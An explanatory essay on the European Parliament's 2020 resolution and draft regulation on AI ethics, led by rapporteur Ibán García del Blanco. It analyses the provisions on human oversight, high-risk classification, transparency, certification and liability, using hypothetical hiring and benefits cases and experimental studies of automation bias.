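# Human oversight, transparency and accountability in Ibán García del Blanco's 2020 European Parliament framework for AI

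## What did the European Parliament ask for in October 2020, and what was García del Blanco's part?

Most European Union laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then amend the proposal and vote on it. On 20 October 2020, the Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose a regulation on ethical principles for artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies, and attached a full draft of the regulation.

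Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, wrote the first draft as rapporteur. A rapporteur also negotiates changes with the other political groups and steers the report through committee and plenary. García del Blanco sat in the Parliament from 2019 to 2024 and was a vice-chair of its Legal Affairs Committee until January 2022.

The attached regulation (the 2020 proposal) never became law. The Commission published its own bill six months later, and that bill became the AI Act of 2024. The 2020 proposal is still worth reading closely because it was an attempt to turn widely shared principles into legal duties. Most people who write about AI ethics agree that humans should oversee AI systems, understand them and answer for them, but few of those agreements are binding.

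### A request with a draft law attached

Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Parliament can, by a majority of all its members, ask the Commission to propose a law it thinks the Union needs. It cannot introduce the bill itself. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons. The 2020 proposal therefore did not bind any company or government, and the Commission was free to write something different.

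The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which the Legal Affairs Committee sent to plenary, has an annex drafted like a finished act. The annex opens by citing a Commission proposal that did not yet exist, and it has "XX" in place of the date of application.

García del Blanco chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, over a directive, which each state has to write into its own law. He was concerned that separate national rules with no common benchmark could break up the single market.

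### Why guidance was not enough

The EU already had a statement of AI ethics. According to Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI*, the Commission set up an expert group in 2018, whose Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI came out in April 2019. The group describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and its guidelines turn these three conditions into seven more specific requirements.

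The Parliament used almost the whole list from the guidelines. One paragraph of the committee's resolution lists human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and privacy and data governance. Much of the 2020 proposal follows the same headings, with one article on human oversight, another on safety, transparency and accountability, and others on bias, social responsibility, the environment and privacy. The proposal also refers to the guidelines as one of several existing standards for good governance.

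The Parliament rejected relying on guidelines alone. The committee called them "a good starting point" but wrote that they "cannot ensure that developers, deployers and users act fairly". It said ethical principles would work only if they were written into law and someone identifiable checked compliance. The 2020 proposal therefore gave each member state an independent supervisory authority, which would assess high-risk systems and issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance" to those that passed. It also gave people a right to seek redress for harm, which a voluntary code cannot create.

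García del Blanco made the same case in less legal language in the explanatory statement, the rapporteur's own part of a report, which the committee does not vote on. He opened with a scene from the 1982 film *Blade Runner*. Rachael, who works for a company that makes humanoid robots called replicants, tells the bounty hunter Deckard that he seems to think the company's work is of no benefit to the public. Deckard answers that replicants are like any other machine, "either a benefit or a hazard", and that if they are a benefit, they are not his problem. García del Blanco argued that public authorities cannot adopt "Deckard's professional cynicism" and have to care about the benefits as much as the hazards.

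He used the scene again to answer those who wanted to let the industry regulate itself. Public institutions, he wrote, have "aims that go beyond mere economic profitability", including preventing discrimination and making society fairer and more environmentally sustainable. This is a fairly weak argument against self-regulation. He gave no example of a company that had ignored the 2019 guidelines, which were only eighteen months old when the plenary voted. The committee made the stronger point that a company that ignored the guidelines would have broken no rule and faced no inspector.

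García del Blanco defended transparency on democratic grounds. Authorities would have to make sure that decisions taken with the help of AI, large or small, did not come out of "obscure and inaccessible mathematical formulas". He also made a commercial argument, that strict rules would earn European AI a reputation for trustworthiness in the rest of the world. His political group, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), quoted him on the day of the committee vote in *With binding standards on ethics, we can make AI safer*. He said AI was "fast becoming part of our everyday lives", so it was time to look seriously at its opportunities and risks.

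### What changed between the draft and the vote

García del Blanco's draft, which the committee first debated in May 2020, went further than the text the Parliament adopted. Its duties on human oversight and safety applied to any AI system. It used the category "high-risk" more narrowly, to decide which systems a national authority had to assess, and defined it rather circularly, as technology that carried a significant risk of breaching the regulation's own ethical principles. The draft also called for a new European Agency for Artificial Intelligence, according to eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*.

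The proposed agency was the first part to meet opposition. Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* reports that most of the political groups questioned it in a debate on 12 May: the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the liberal Renew Europe, the conservative ECR and the far-right Identity and Democracy (ID). García del Blanco said he was willing to rewrite that part, provided the objection was not just about money. If there was to be no agency, he told colleagues, "it should only be because there is no added value".

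Axel Voss, a German EPP member who was also the rapporteur for a companion text on civil liability, proposed amendments to delete the agency wherever it appeared. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*, a page in a database of parliamentary records, includes his proposed recital, which gives the aim as "to avoid creation of another one agency". Stéphane Séjourné, a French Renew member, also wanted to remove the agency. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)*, he asked the Commission to consider giving the work to an existing body instead, such as ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), the European Data Protection Supervisor or the European Ombudsman. Karen Melchior, though also in Renew, was open to an "existing or new" agency, according to Parltrack's *128 Amendments of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2020/2012(INL)*.

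The compromise left the question open. It assigned coordination to the Commission "and/or" any other EU body that might later be given the task. The committee named as examples the three bodies that Séjourné had suggested. In his explanatory statement, García del Blanco still promises that a European agency will align national rules.

The same members pushed for the other large change, confining the binding duties to high-risk systems. Voss wanted to exempt all other systems from the regulation entirely. Séjourné proposed a test based on both the sector and the manner of use, with a closed list of high-risk technologies in an annex, and Melchior supported the same approach. The Commission had already proposed special obligations for high-risk applications in its white paper on AI, published that February.

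García del Blanco conceded most of this, but not all of it. In the committee's final text, the chapter containing the specific duties applies only to high-risk systems. The regulation as a whole still covers all AI, and a short article requires every system to respect human dignity, autonomy and safety. General governance standards also apply to all systems. The text keeps the protection for whistle-blowers, which Voss had tried to delete, but Voss did obtain looser wording on when people must be able to regain control of a system.

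Agence Europe later reported that by late September the negotiators had produced 75 pages of compromises, drawing on the opinions of seven other committees. The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report on 1 October by 20 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. Voss, Séjourné and Melchior voted for it. Three ID members abstained, as did Manon Aubry of the Left group.

The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) records that the plenary then approved the text on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. Article 225 required 353 votes, a majority of the 705 members. The margin suggests that the compromises had worked, and that a broad majority, from the centre-right to the Greens, could accept binding rules on AI as long as most of them applied only to the riskier uses.

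### Which systems count as high-risk

Nearly all the duties in the 2020 proposal depend on the high-risk label. The committee's text sets out the test for that label in an article on risk assessment and an annex with two columns. The first column lists eight sectors: employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, finance (with banking and insurance), defence and security, and parts of the public sector such as border control and the courts. The second lists fourteen uses or purposes, including recruitment, grading students, granting loans, medical treatment and automated driving.

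The annex's list is "exhaustive and cumulative", meaning that a system can be labelled high-risk only if both its sector and its use are listed. The national authority must also find a significant risk of injury or harm in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules. To judge severity, it would look at the extent of the possible harm, the number of people affected, the total value of the damage and the effect on society as a whole.

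Some invented examples show how the two columns would sort systems:

| System | Listed sector? | Listed use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Yes, employment | Yes, recruitment | Goes to the authority's risk assessment |
| A tool that books hospital appointments | Yes, healthcare | No | Not high-risk |
| A music recommender | No | No | Not high-risk |
| A tool that targets voters for a political party | None that clearly fits | Yes, political campaigns | Doubtful |

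The last row shows a flaw. Election campaigns appear among the uses, but no listed sector obviously contains them, so on a strict reading a voter-targeting system might not be covered. Waste management and emissions control have a similar problem. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had removed the environment from the list of sectors and added finance and insurance, yet both uses stayed in the list of uses. The entry covering trading, brokering and taxation also ends in "etc.", even though the list is meant to be exhaustive.

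The Commission could have fixed some of this later, because the proposal gave it five years in which it could update the annex through delegated acts. These are rules that the Commission adopts on its own unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

Voss had proposed a different definition, under which a system was high-risk if, operating autonomously, it could cause harm in a way that was "random and impossible to predict in advance". That may suit accidents involving robots or self-driving cars, but it suits discrimination much less well, because if hiring software consistently marked women down, the harm would be predictable. The committee's text drops the requirement of randomness and refers to fundamental rights instead, which was surely the better choice for a law about ethics.

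### Developers, deployers and users

The 2020 proposal divides responsibility among three roles. One is the developer, any person or organisation whose decisions "determine and control the course or manner" of a system's development. Development covers designing algorithms, writing software, and collecting and managing training data.

A deployer has a controlling or managing role in a system's deployment. Deployment includes both running a system and placing it on the market, so the term "deployer" can cover the company that sells a product as well as the organisation that operates it. The AI Act uses the term more narrowly. The definition requires a deployer to take decisions, exercise control over the risk and benefit from the deployment. However, a recital in the same text refers to controlling the risk *or* benefiting from the deployment, which would include more people. A court would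 probably have had to decide which reading was right.

A user is anyone who uses the technology for any purpose other than development or deployment.

A firm that designs software to rank job applicants is its developer. An employer that decides to run the software, controls how it works in practice and saves money by it is a deployer. A separate company that markets the software is probably a deployer too. An outside recruiter who consults the rankings but has no say over how the system runs would be a user. One organisation can hold several roles at once, as when a bank builds its own system for deciding on loans.

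The applicant, whom the software may reject, fits none of these definitions. The committee's resolution stresses the "asymmetry" between those who use AI and those who are subject to it, but the proposal has no separate term for people in the applicant's position. Their main protection is the right to redress, which is open to anyone whom a high-risk system harms in breach of the regulation or other EU law.

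## What did full human oversight and regaining control mean?

The first principle in the 2020 proposal is that AI should be "human-centric, human-made and human-controlled". Article 7 sets out the resulting duties for high-risk systems. The definitions article defines fifteen terms, from "artificial intelligence" to "good governance", but not those three descriptions of AI or "oversight". Readers have to work out what they mean from the resolution and the recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law.

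### Three adjectives without definitions

"Human-centric" is the easiest of the three terms. Under the European Parliament committee's resolution, AI must always serve human beings "and never the other way round", and a recital adds that it should complement human abilities, not substitute for them. In Euronews' *Artificial intelligence must always be designed to benefit humans, says MEP* (2021), García del Blanco contrasted a "human-centered perspective" with the mass surveillance of citizens in China. He was speaking in April 2021, the day before the Commission presented its own bill. The idea is too broad to settle many real disputes. For example, software that ranks job applicants may serve the employer well and the applicants badly, and being "human-centric" doesn't determine whose interests should come first.

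"Human-made" is more puzzling, since it seems to be true of all AI. Lazcoz Moratinos (2020) notes in *Análisis de la propuesta de reglamento sobre los principios éticos* that the Spanish version has "antropogénicas". The word means "of human origin", as in anthropogenic emissions. According to the resolution's opening recital, humans develop, deploy and use AI, and their choices determine whether society benefits. This suggests that "human-made" is mainly a point about responsibility, in that people can't blame a machine they built and chose to use.

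However, the resolution also refers to development, deployment and use "including but not exclusively by human beings". The committee evidently expected machines to do some of this work, but the proposal has no separate rule for AI built by other AI.

### Watching a system and stepping in

The term "human-controlled" has the most legal content. Under Article 7, people must develop, deploy and use high-risk systems in a way that "guarantees full human oversight at any time". People must also be able to regain full control "when needed", including by altering or halting the system. Oversight is therefore continuous, but people need to regain control only when something has gone wrong.

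The article does not assign either duty to a particular person. A company could argue that it had complied by installing a dashboard and a stop button, even if nobody looked at the dashboard or was allowed to press the button.

Recital 10 is more specific. It covers decisions that AI makes and also those that it only informs, so a human signature at the end does not put a system beyond its reach. Both kinds should remain subject to "meaningful human review, judgment, intervention and control". When a system may be breaking the law or the ethical principles, its deployer or user should be able, however complex the technology, to take steps such as these:

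- trigger a fail-safe shutdown, which stops the system in a way that leaves people safe;
- alter its operation, for instance by changing the score below which it refuses a loan;
- halt it;
- return it to an earlier state in which it worked safely.

The right way to regain control depends on the system. A bank can halt its loan software for an afternoon without much harm, but a self-driving car that simply halts on a motorway may kill its passengers. A fail-safe shutdown would require the car to pull over first.

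The word "meaningful" appears in recital 10 but not in Article 7. Recitals help courts interpret a law but have no binding force of their own. Lazcoz Moratinos raised the same problem with the neighbouring recital, on the severity of harm, and thought its criteria belonged in the articles.

### From "at any time" to "when needed"

García del Blanco's draft was stricter about regaining control than the adopted resolution. According to eucrim, a main feature of the draft was that people could retrieve control "at any time". The resolution has "when needed" instead. Voss's group, the EPP, pushed for this change. Parltrack's *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI related to 2020/2012(INL)* includes amendments by another EPP member that make the change in both the resolution and the article. The table compares the two versions.

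| Provision | Draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Control "at any time", for all AI | Control "when needed", for high-risk AI |
| Article on human control | Control "at any time", where there is a risk of breaching the ethical principles | Full control "when needed", with no stated trigger |
| Recital on human control | Alter or halt the system | Fail-safe shutdown, alter, halt, or return to an earlier safe state |

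The committee gave people more ways to intervene but weakened the guarantee that they could always do so. Under "when needed", a developer can build a system that nobody can interrupt during certain phases, as long as nobody needs to. The wording "at any time" would have prohibited this.

A reasonable argument for the looser wording is that taking over from an automated car halfway through an emergency manoeuvre may be more dangerous than letting it finish. But someone has to decide in advance when people will need control. That would often be the developer, who has a commercial interest in keeping the list of such situations short and cannot foresee every failure.

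The committee could have reassured industry without this concession. Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish member of Renew, proposed limiting the paragraph in the resolution to high-risk systems but keeping "at any time", according to Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)*. The committee instead narrowed the scope and also weakened the wording. It changed "oversight" in that paragraph to "democratic oversight" as well, which sounds more like a job for parliaments and public bodies than for the person operating the system.

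### Stricter lines for public decisions, courts and weapons

The resolution is stricter about the state's use of AI. Under it, member states should let AI replace the decisions of public authorities only if there is thorough evidence that the AI is trustworthy. Where fundamental liberties are at stake, human intervention and review must also be "possible or systematic". Systematic review means that a person looks at every case, but if review is only possible, a person may look at a case only when someone complains.

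Other paragraphs go further, stating that AI should not take public-sector decisions autonomously if they have a direct and significant impact on citizens' rights and obligations. AI "should never replace humans in issuing judgments", and court decisions on bail or probation must always involve human judgement. Decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects must also involve human judgement. Read literally, this is a contradiction, because a decision that involves human judgement is not solely automated. The committee probably meant that no such decision should be left to a machine alone.

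These limits are in the resolution but not in the articles of the proposed regulation, so the Commission could have adopted every article and still left them out. Vázquez Lázara had suggested a recital for the regulation under which systems that replace public decisions should allow for "human verification and due process". The committee's version keeps the impact assessment he also wanted, but it drops the sentence on human verification and refers only to systems that support public decisions.

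The resolution calls for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems that can strike without meaningful human control. For other military AI, a human commander must define the mission. People must be able to detect when a system goes beyond that mission, or does something escalatory or unintended, and then disengage or deactivate it. This list of events that should prompt someone to step in is the closest the committee came to explaining "when needed", and it gave no such list for civilian systems. Military systems should also carry a "black box" that records every data transaction.

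Responsibility for military AI must rest entirely with human operators. The resolution refers to three models of control: human in the loop, on the loop and in command. In common usage, a person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, and a person in command decides whether and how to use it. The three models are not equally strict, and the committee did not explain how one system could follow all of them.

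In a later resolution, members of the Parliament similarly wanted humans to be able to correct or disable AI that behaves in unforeseen ways, according to the Parliament's *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*. The resolution passed by 364 votes to 274, a much narrower margin than in October 2020.

### An example: a benefits office

Suppose a social security office uses a system to decide claims for housing benefit. Social security is a listed sector and such decisions are a listed use, so assume the national authority has labelled the system high-risk. After a software update, the system starts treating gaps in employment as a sign of fraud and refuses valid claims.

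Before people can regain control, someone has to notice the problem. If the office normally refuses 10% of claims and now refuses 16%, a caseworker who checks 20 files a day will see about three refusals instead of two, which could easily be chance. A manager who sees all 2,000 claims in a week will find 320 refusals instead of 200, which is hard to miss. Article 7 requires full oversight, but it does not specify whether the overseer should see single files, totals or both. The rejected claimants may well notice first, but they have no role in the oversight.

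Under recital 10, the deployer or the user should be able to stop the system. The office is the deployer, and a caseworker might count as a user or simply as part of the office. Either way, the recital is about whether the technology can be stopped, and it does not give a junior employee the authority to stop it against a manager's wishes.

The system should then return to a "previous state restoring safe functionalities", which here could be the version from before the update. But if the system had refused valid claims from its first day, there would be no safe version to return to, and the staff would have to handle claims by hand. Simply halting the system could also leave people without money for rent. Restoring the old software would not reverse the refusals already sent. The proposal includes a right to redress, and the resolution calls for impartial human review of complaints, but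 neither requires the office to reopen those cases on its own initiative.

The proposal also has no rule on who the overseer should be, what they must know or how long they may spend on a file. It sets no deadline for halting a system that has gone wrong. Even a very short deadline would help the benefits office little if nobody noticed the problem for a month.

### Do people correct the machine?

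The 2020 proposal assumes that a person in charge can correct the machine. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, observed that people often take ethical AI to require human control. But such control can fail in two common ways. People may rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested how well people oversee AI in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported on the project in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). The team described the design in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

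The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they borrowed money and chose how much to pay back. The team used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while a "fair" model left both out.

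The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to make twelve choices, each between two applicants. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 had advice from the generic one. The professionals who received advice could see how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers also told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

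Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people overrode the fair model to suit such preferences, so the overseers added their own bias as well as failing to remove the discriminatory model's.

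Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference abstract that people followed the advice in 55% of cases. That rate does not suggest blind obedience. If the figure counts every pair, someone choosing at random would have agreed with the advice about half the time. It is more worrying that people followed the advice no less often when it was discriminatory.

Some of the professionals may have followed the generic model deliberately, so automation bias may not be the main explanation. They earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two on the data the team had (91% against 85% for hiring). In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An alert and competent overseer can still allow discrimination because the employer gains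 from it.

The experiment is a limited test of Article 7. The stakes were a few euros, and only 13 people took part in the follow-up. The professionals could reject individual recommendations but could not alter or halt the model, so the results do not show whether someone with that power would have noticed a pattern and intervened.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment on race that supports the same conclusion. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. They chose first without advice, then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the advice. In a 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, also judged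 many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems to be too optimistic.

### Training, time and authority

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it works when overseers have the training, time and authority to do it properly, and there is some evidence for this. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, studied how people and automated systems work together in lending and concluded that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which suggests that at least some of them wanted to do the job well. In the Washington experiment, one intervention reduced bias by 13%.

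This evidence is weaker than the evidence against. A case study can show that loan officers have information a model lacks, but not how often they catch the model's mistakes. Gaudeul and colleagues varied the advice people received, not their training, time or authority, so their results neither support nor refute the reply. A 13% reduction is welcome but modest.

The remedy also depends on why oversight fails. The European Commission's page on the study distinguishes soft measures, which help well-intentioned people use AI properly, from hard ones, which restrict people with bad intentions. Training, a soft measure, could help a caseworker at the benefits office recognise a wrongful refusal, but it would do little about a manager who was pleased with the savings. To guard against such a manager, the office would need someone who sees the weekly totals and can stop the system without the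 manager's permission, but Article 7 did not require this.

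## What did developers, deployers and users have to show, and to whom?

Article 8 of the 2020 proposal sets seven duties on safety, transparency and accountability for high-risk systems and makes "the developer, deployer or user" responsible for demonstrating that a system meets them. A company would therefore have had to keep evidence of its system's safety that someone outside the company could check.

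### Seven duties

The European Parliament committee's text starts with security. A system must meet minimum cybersecurity standards in proportion to its risk, and must also prevent anyone from exploiting "any technical vulnerabilities". A careful company could meet the first requirement and still breach the second, because hardly any large piece of software is free of exploitable flaws.

The system also needs safeguards, including a fall-back plan for safety or security problems. For recruitment software, the plan might be for staff to read the applications themselves.

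Under the reliability duty, a system must perform as its user can reasonably expect, and all its operations must be reproducible. Reproducibility is easy for a fixed formula that scores CVs, since the same CV gets the same score every time. It is harder for a system that keeps learning from new data, because the developer would have to store every version. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the developer would have to record the random choices as well.

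The system must also be accurate. If some errors are unavoidable, it must indicate to deployers and users how likely they are, for instance through disclaimer messages. But a single error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose software wrongly ranks 50 of 1,000 applicants, or 5%. If 100 of the applicants have had a career break and 23 of them are ranked wrongly, the error rate is 23% for that group and 3% for everyone else. Article 8 does not require separate figures for each group, although the next article prohibits discrimination. Errors in hiring are also hard to measure, because an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done the job.

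The remaining duties concern explanation, disclosure and repair. A system must be "easily explainable", so that someone can review its technical processes. It must inform users that they are dealing with AI and disclose its capabilities, accuracy and limitations. If it fails any of these requirements, people must be able to disable the functions concerned and return to an earlier safe state, much as under Article 7. (The committee's drafting slipped here, because the list of failures that trigger this last duty includes the duty itself.)

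### Who would have seen what

The 2020 resolution and the attached proposal offer different information to the person affected, the supervisory authority and the public.

| Audience | What they would get | Part of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | Notice, reasons and a route to a human decision-maker | Mostly the resolution and recitals |
| Supervisory authority | Documentation and audits | Article 8 |
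| Supervisory authority | Source code, development tools and data, when strictly necessary | The resolution and recitals |
| Public | Very little | A few suggestions in the resolution |

Under the resolution, consumers should be told when an algorithmic system is in use, how it reaches its decisions and how it could affect them. They should also know how to reach a human with the power to decide, and how to contest a decision and have it corrected. Employers that use AI in recruitment should tell job applicants so in writing and explain how to request a human review that could reverse an automated decision.

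Article 8, however, requires disclosure only to developers, deployers and users, and an applicant is none of these. A recital adds that citizens should know when they face automated decision-making, but no article makes this a duty towards applicants. Applicants, who had the most at stake, would have depended on the non-binding parts of the text or on existing data protection law.

Developers and deployers would have had to give the authority much more. Where a risk assessment called for it, they would hand over documentation on design and use. When "strictly necessary", they would also provide source code, development tools and data. The committee compared this to legal deposit, under which publishers send copies of their books to a national library. The comparison is odd because readers can usually consult a deposited book, while the authority would presumably have kept the code confidential.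 Article 8 mentions only documentation and audits, so a developer could have argued that the authority had no power to demand code.

Any access had to be "in full respect" of the law on data protection, privacy, intellectual property and trade secrets. This could mean that the authority may see the code but must keep it confidential, or that a developer may refuse because the code is secret. The first reading is more sensible, because companies treat most commercial source code as secret, so the second would leave very little to inspect. But the committee did not say which it meant, or who decides what is strictly necessary.

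Data protection also makes inspection harder. An inspector checking whether software marks down women or ethnic minorities needs to know which applicants belong to those groups, and that is often sensitive personal data. The resolution stresses the role of lawful reverse-engineering, which means working out how a system functions by studying the finished product. For example, an inspector could submit pairs of invented CVs that differ in one detail and compare the scores, without needing the source code or any real applicant's data.

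The public would have had no register of high-risk systems and no right to read the assessments. The resolution does suggest that, where public money has paid for much of a system, "consideration could be given" to publishing its code, non-personal data and trained model, if the developer agrees.

### Explaining a black box

In paragraph 23 of the resolution, the committee accepted that people cannot always explain why a model has reached a particular result, as with "black box algorithms", but it also made explainability one of the preconditions for accountability. Read strictly, this means that nobody can properly answer for a black-box system, so nobody should use one where the stakes are high, though the committee did not draw that conclusion.

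Under Recital 19, the degree of explainability should depend on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, and it must be "sufficient for challenging them and for seeking redress". If a process remains unintelligible, auditability, traceability and transparency should address the problem.

For someone whose job application has failed, a "sufficient" explanation would give her a fact to check and an argument to make, without requiring her to understand the mathematics. She could use "The software counted your eleven months of parental leave as unemployment, and without this you would have ranked 31st, not 180th" to challenge the decision. "The system considers experience, education and skills" would give her nothing to dispute.

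This is a good test, because it ties the explanation to what the person needs it for. It is hard to apply when a model's developer can only produce the first kind of explanation. Whether an employer can use that model for hiring depends on whether "sufficient" is a true minimum or audits and records can stand in for an explanation. An audit may well show that the software generally marks down people with career breaks, but it may not show why one applicant came 180th. Article 8 does not resolve this. Its phrase "easily explainable" sounds stricter than the recital, but its purpose is technical review, so an explanation that only an engineer can follow might satisfy it.

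An explanation also has to be true. An employer could ask a language model why it ranked someone low, but the answer is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the ranking. Rerunning the ranking with one detail changed is a better test of the system, though it shows only the effect of that detail.

Even an accurate explanation may not make overseers more careful. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see what had driven the advice, and they still followed the discriminatory model. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether explanations help people seek redress, because a rejected applicant has a much stronger motive to use an explanation than the employer's staff do.

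### Assessment, certificate and complaints

The supervisory authority would assess every high-risk system against all the duties in the chapter, including those on bias, privacy and the environment, and would then monitor it. If the assessment was positive, the authority would have to issue a European certificate of ethical compliance. Companies with lower-risk systems could apply for the certificate voluntarily.

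The resolution suggests making the certificate a condition for selling high-risk AI to public bodies. This could have been a strong incentive, since governments buy a lot of software. But no article prohibits companies from selling uncertified high-risk systems, and the proposal sets no fines.

A system that passed its assessment would count as compliant until the authority decided to assess it again, on its own initiative or at the request of a developer, deployer or user. The proposal has no rule on which software updates require a new assessment. A system could therefore change considerably and keep its certificate, unless the authority noticed the change through its monitoring.

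People affected by a system cannot request a new assessment under that rule, but another article makes the authority the first point of contact for suspected breaches. The authority must then assess compliance, to support people's right to contest decisions and seek redress. This may be the most useful part of the scheme for an ordinary person, because an authority can examine records that an applicant would never see.

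Article 13, on the right to redress, relies on a broad definition of harm that includes financial loss, loss of privacy and loss of a job opportunity, but it does not specify a remedy or who has to prove what. In the resolution, Parliament asks member states to provide affordable procedures and enough funding for consumer organisations to help people bring claims.

The proposal also extends the EU's 2019 directive on whistle-blowers to breaches of the regulation. Companies should set up reporting channels, and nobody should suffer retaliation for using them. Because the company writes the documentation that the authority reads, an engineer who knows that the accuracy tests left out a group of applicants may be the only person able to report it.

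### An example: a wrongly ranked applicant

According to the recitals, developers, deployers and users are responsible "to the extent of their involvement". Developers should build a system in line with the safety features and anticipate misuse "that can reasonably be expected". Deployers and users should respect those features. Responsibility is hard to divide this way when several people have contributed to the same mistake.

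Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for one job and ranks them with software. The developer trained the software on past hires, few of whom had taken a career break. The retailer set the weight for recent experience to its maximum. An outside recruiter, who cannot change the settings, opens only the top 40 applications. A well-qualified woman returning from parental leave is ranked 180th, so nobody reads her application.

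The retailer could blame the developer for the training data and for offering such an extreme setting, and the developer could reply that the retailer chose it. The recruiter could point out that the purpose of a ranking is to avoid reading 400 applications. Each has a reasonable argument, and the recitals contain no method for dividing the blame according to "involvement".

Article 8 also does little to clarify who must prove compliance. The word "or" in "developer, deployer or user" could mean that any of them must be able to prove compliance with every duty. The recruiter would then have to demonstrate the cybersecurity of software that someone else built. It could also mean that proof from one of them is enough, in which case each could leave the task to the others.

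The article requires developers, deployers and users, not the applicant, to demonstrate compliance. But the authority checks their evidence, and nothing in the proposal shifts the burden of proof in a court case, so the applicant might still have to show that a breach caused her loss.

The loss may be small in legal terms. If she should have been among the top 40, and each of them had an equal chance of the job, she lost a 1 in 40 chance. At a salary of €40,000, that chance is worth €1,000 for the first year, which may not cover a lawyer's fees. If the software treats thousands of applicants this way, the total harm is large, but few of them would have a good reason to sue.

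### What critics said in 2020

In June 2020, before the vote, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) welcomed the Commission's white paper and called for a "balanced yet effective" framework. Companies were therefore open to some regulation, although "balanced" leaves room for disagreement about cost.

Fourteen member states, led by Denmark and including France and Poland, warned the EU against "burdensome barriers" to innovation. They wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule".

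Civil society groups had the opposite complaint. The day after the vote, *Attention EU regulators* criticised both the fourteen governments and the Parliament. Chander and Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, wrote the article with Access Now, another digital rights organisation. They argued that the Parliament had failed to draw "a single red line" around even the most harmful uses, such as mass surveillance through facial recognition.

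They also thought the transparency rules fell short. They wanted public registers of the AI systems that public bodies use, and objected that rules limited to high-risk systems would leave other harmful systems unexamined. In their view, whoever develops or deploys a system should have to prove that it respects human rights, through a mandatory impact assessment that anyone could read and challenge.

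Chander and Jakubowska were a little unfair on the burden of proof, since Article 8 requires companies to demonstrate compliance with the safety duties. Their criticism of secrecy is much stronger, because the retailer's rejected applicants could not have read the authority's assessment of the software, let alone challenged it. A right to redress also does little for people whose harm is real but hard to measure. Chander and Jakubowska asked, for example, how someone who stays away from a protest because of facial recognition could put a figure on the loss of freedom.

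### Who pays for the harm?

The Parliament dealt with compensation in Voss's companion resolution. Members adopted it on the same day by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) also has a draft regulation attached, which fills some of the gaps in the ethics text. The draft makes the "operators" of a system liable. One kind has some control over the risk and also benefits from the system, like the retailer. The other continuously shapes the technology and supplies data and essential support, as a developer that hosts its own software might. If there are several operators, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, so the applicant would not have needed to work out how much each one owed. The operators then divide the cost according to how much control each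 had.

The rules depend on the level of risk:

| | High-risk systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict: the operator pays even without fault | The law presumes fault, but the operator can disprove it |
| Defence of having taken due care | No | Yes |
| Maximum for death or injury | €2 million | Set by national law |
| Maximum for property damage or serious immaterial harm with a proven economic loss | €1 million | Set by national law |
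| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No |

However, Voss's liability text defines high risk by the test of "random" harm that the committee had rejected for the ethics text. Recruitment software is on the ethics text's list, but it would probably not have counted as high-risk under Voss's compensation rules, because the people it harms are known applicants. Yet a recital in the liability text lists biased recruitment as an example of severe harm.

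The applicant would therefore have had to rely on the presumption of fault. The retailer could have avoided liability by showing that it had chosen suitable software, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates. If the software had a certificate from a scheme like the voluntary one the Commission was planning, a court would have presumed that the retailer had chosen it with care. This could have helped the retailer avoid paying the applicant, even though the certificate was meant to protect applicants.

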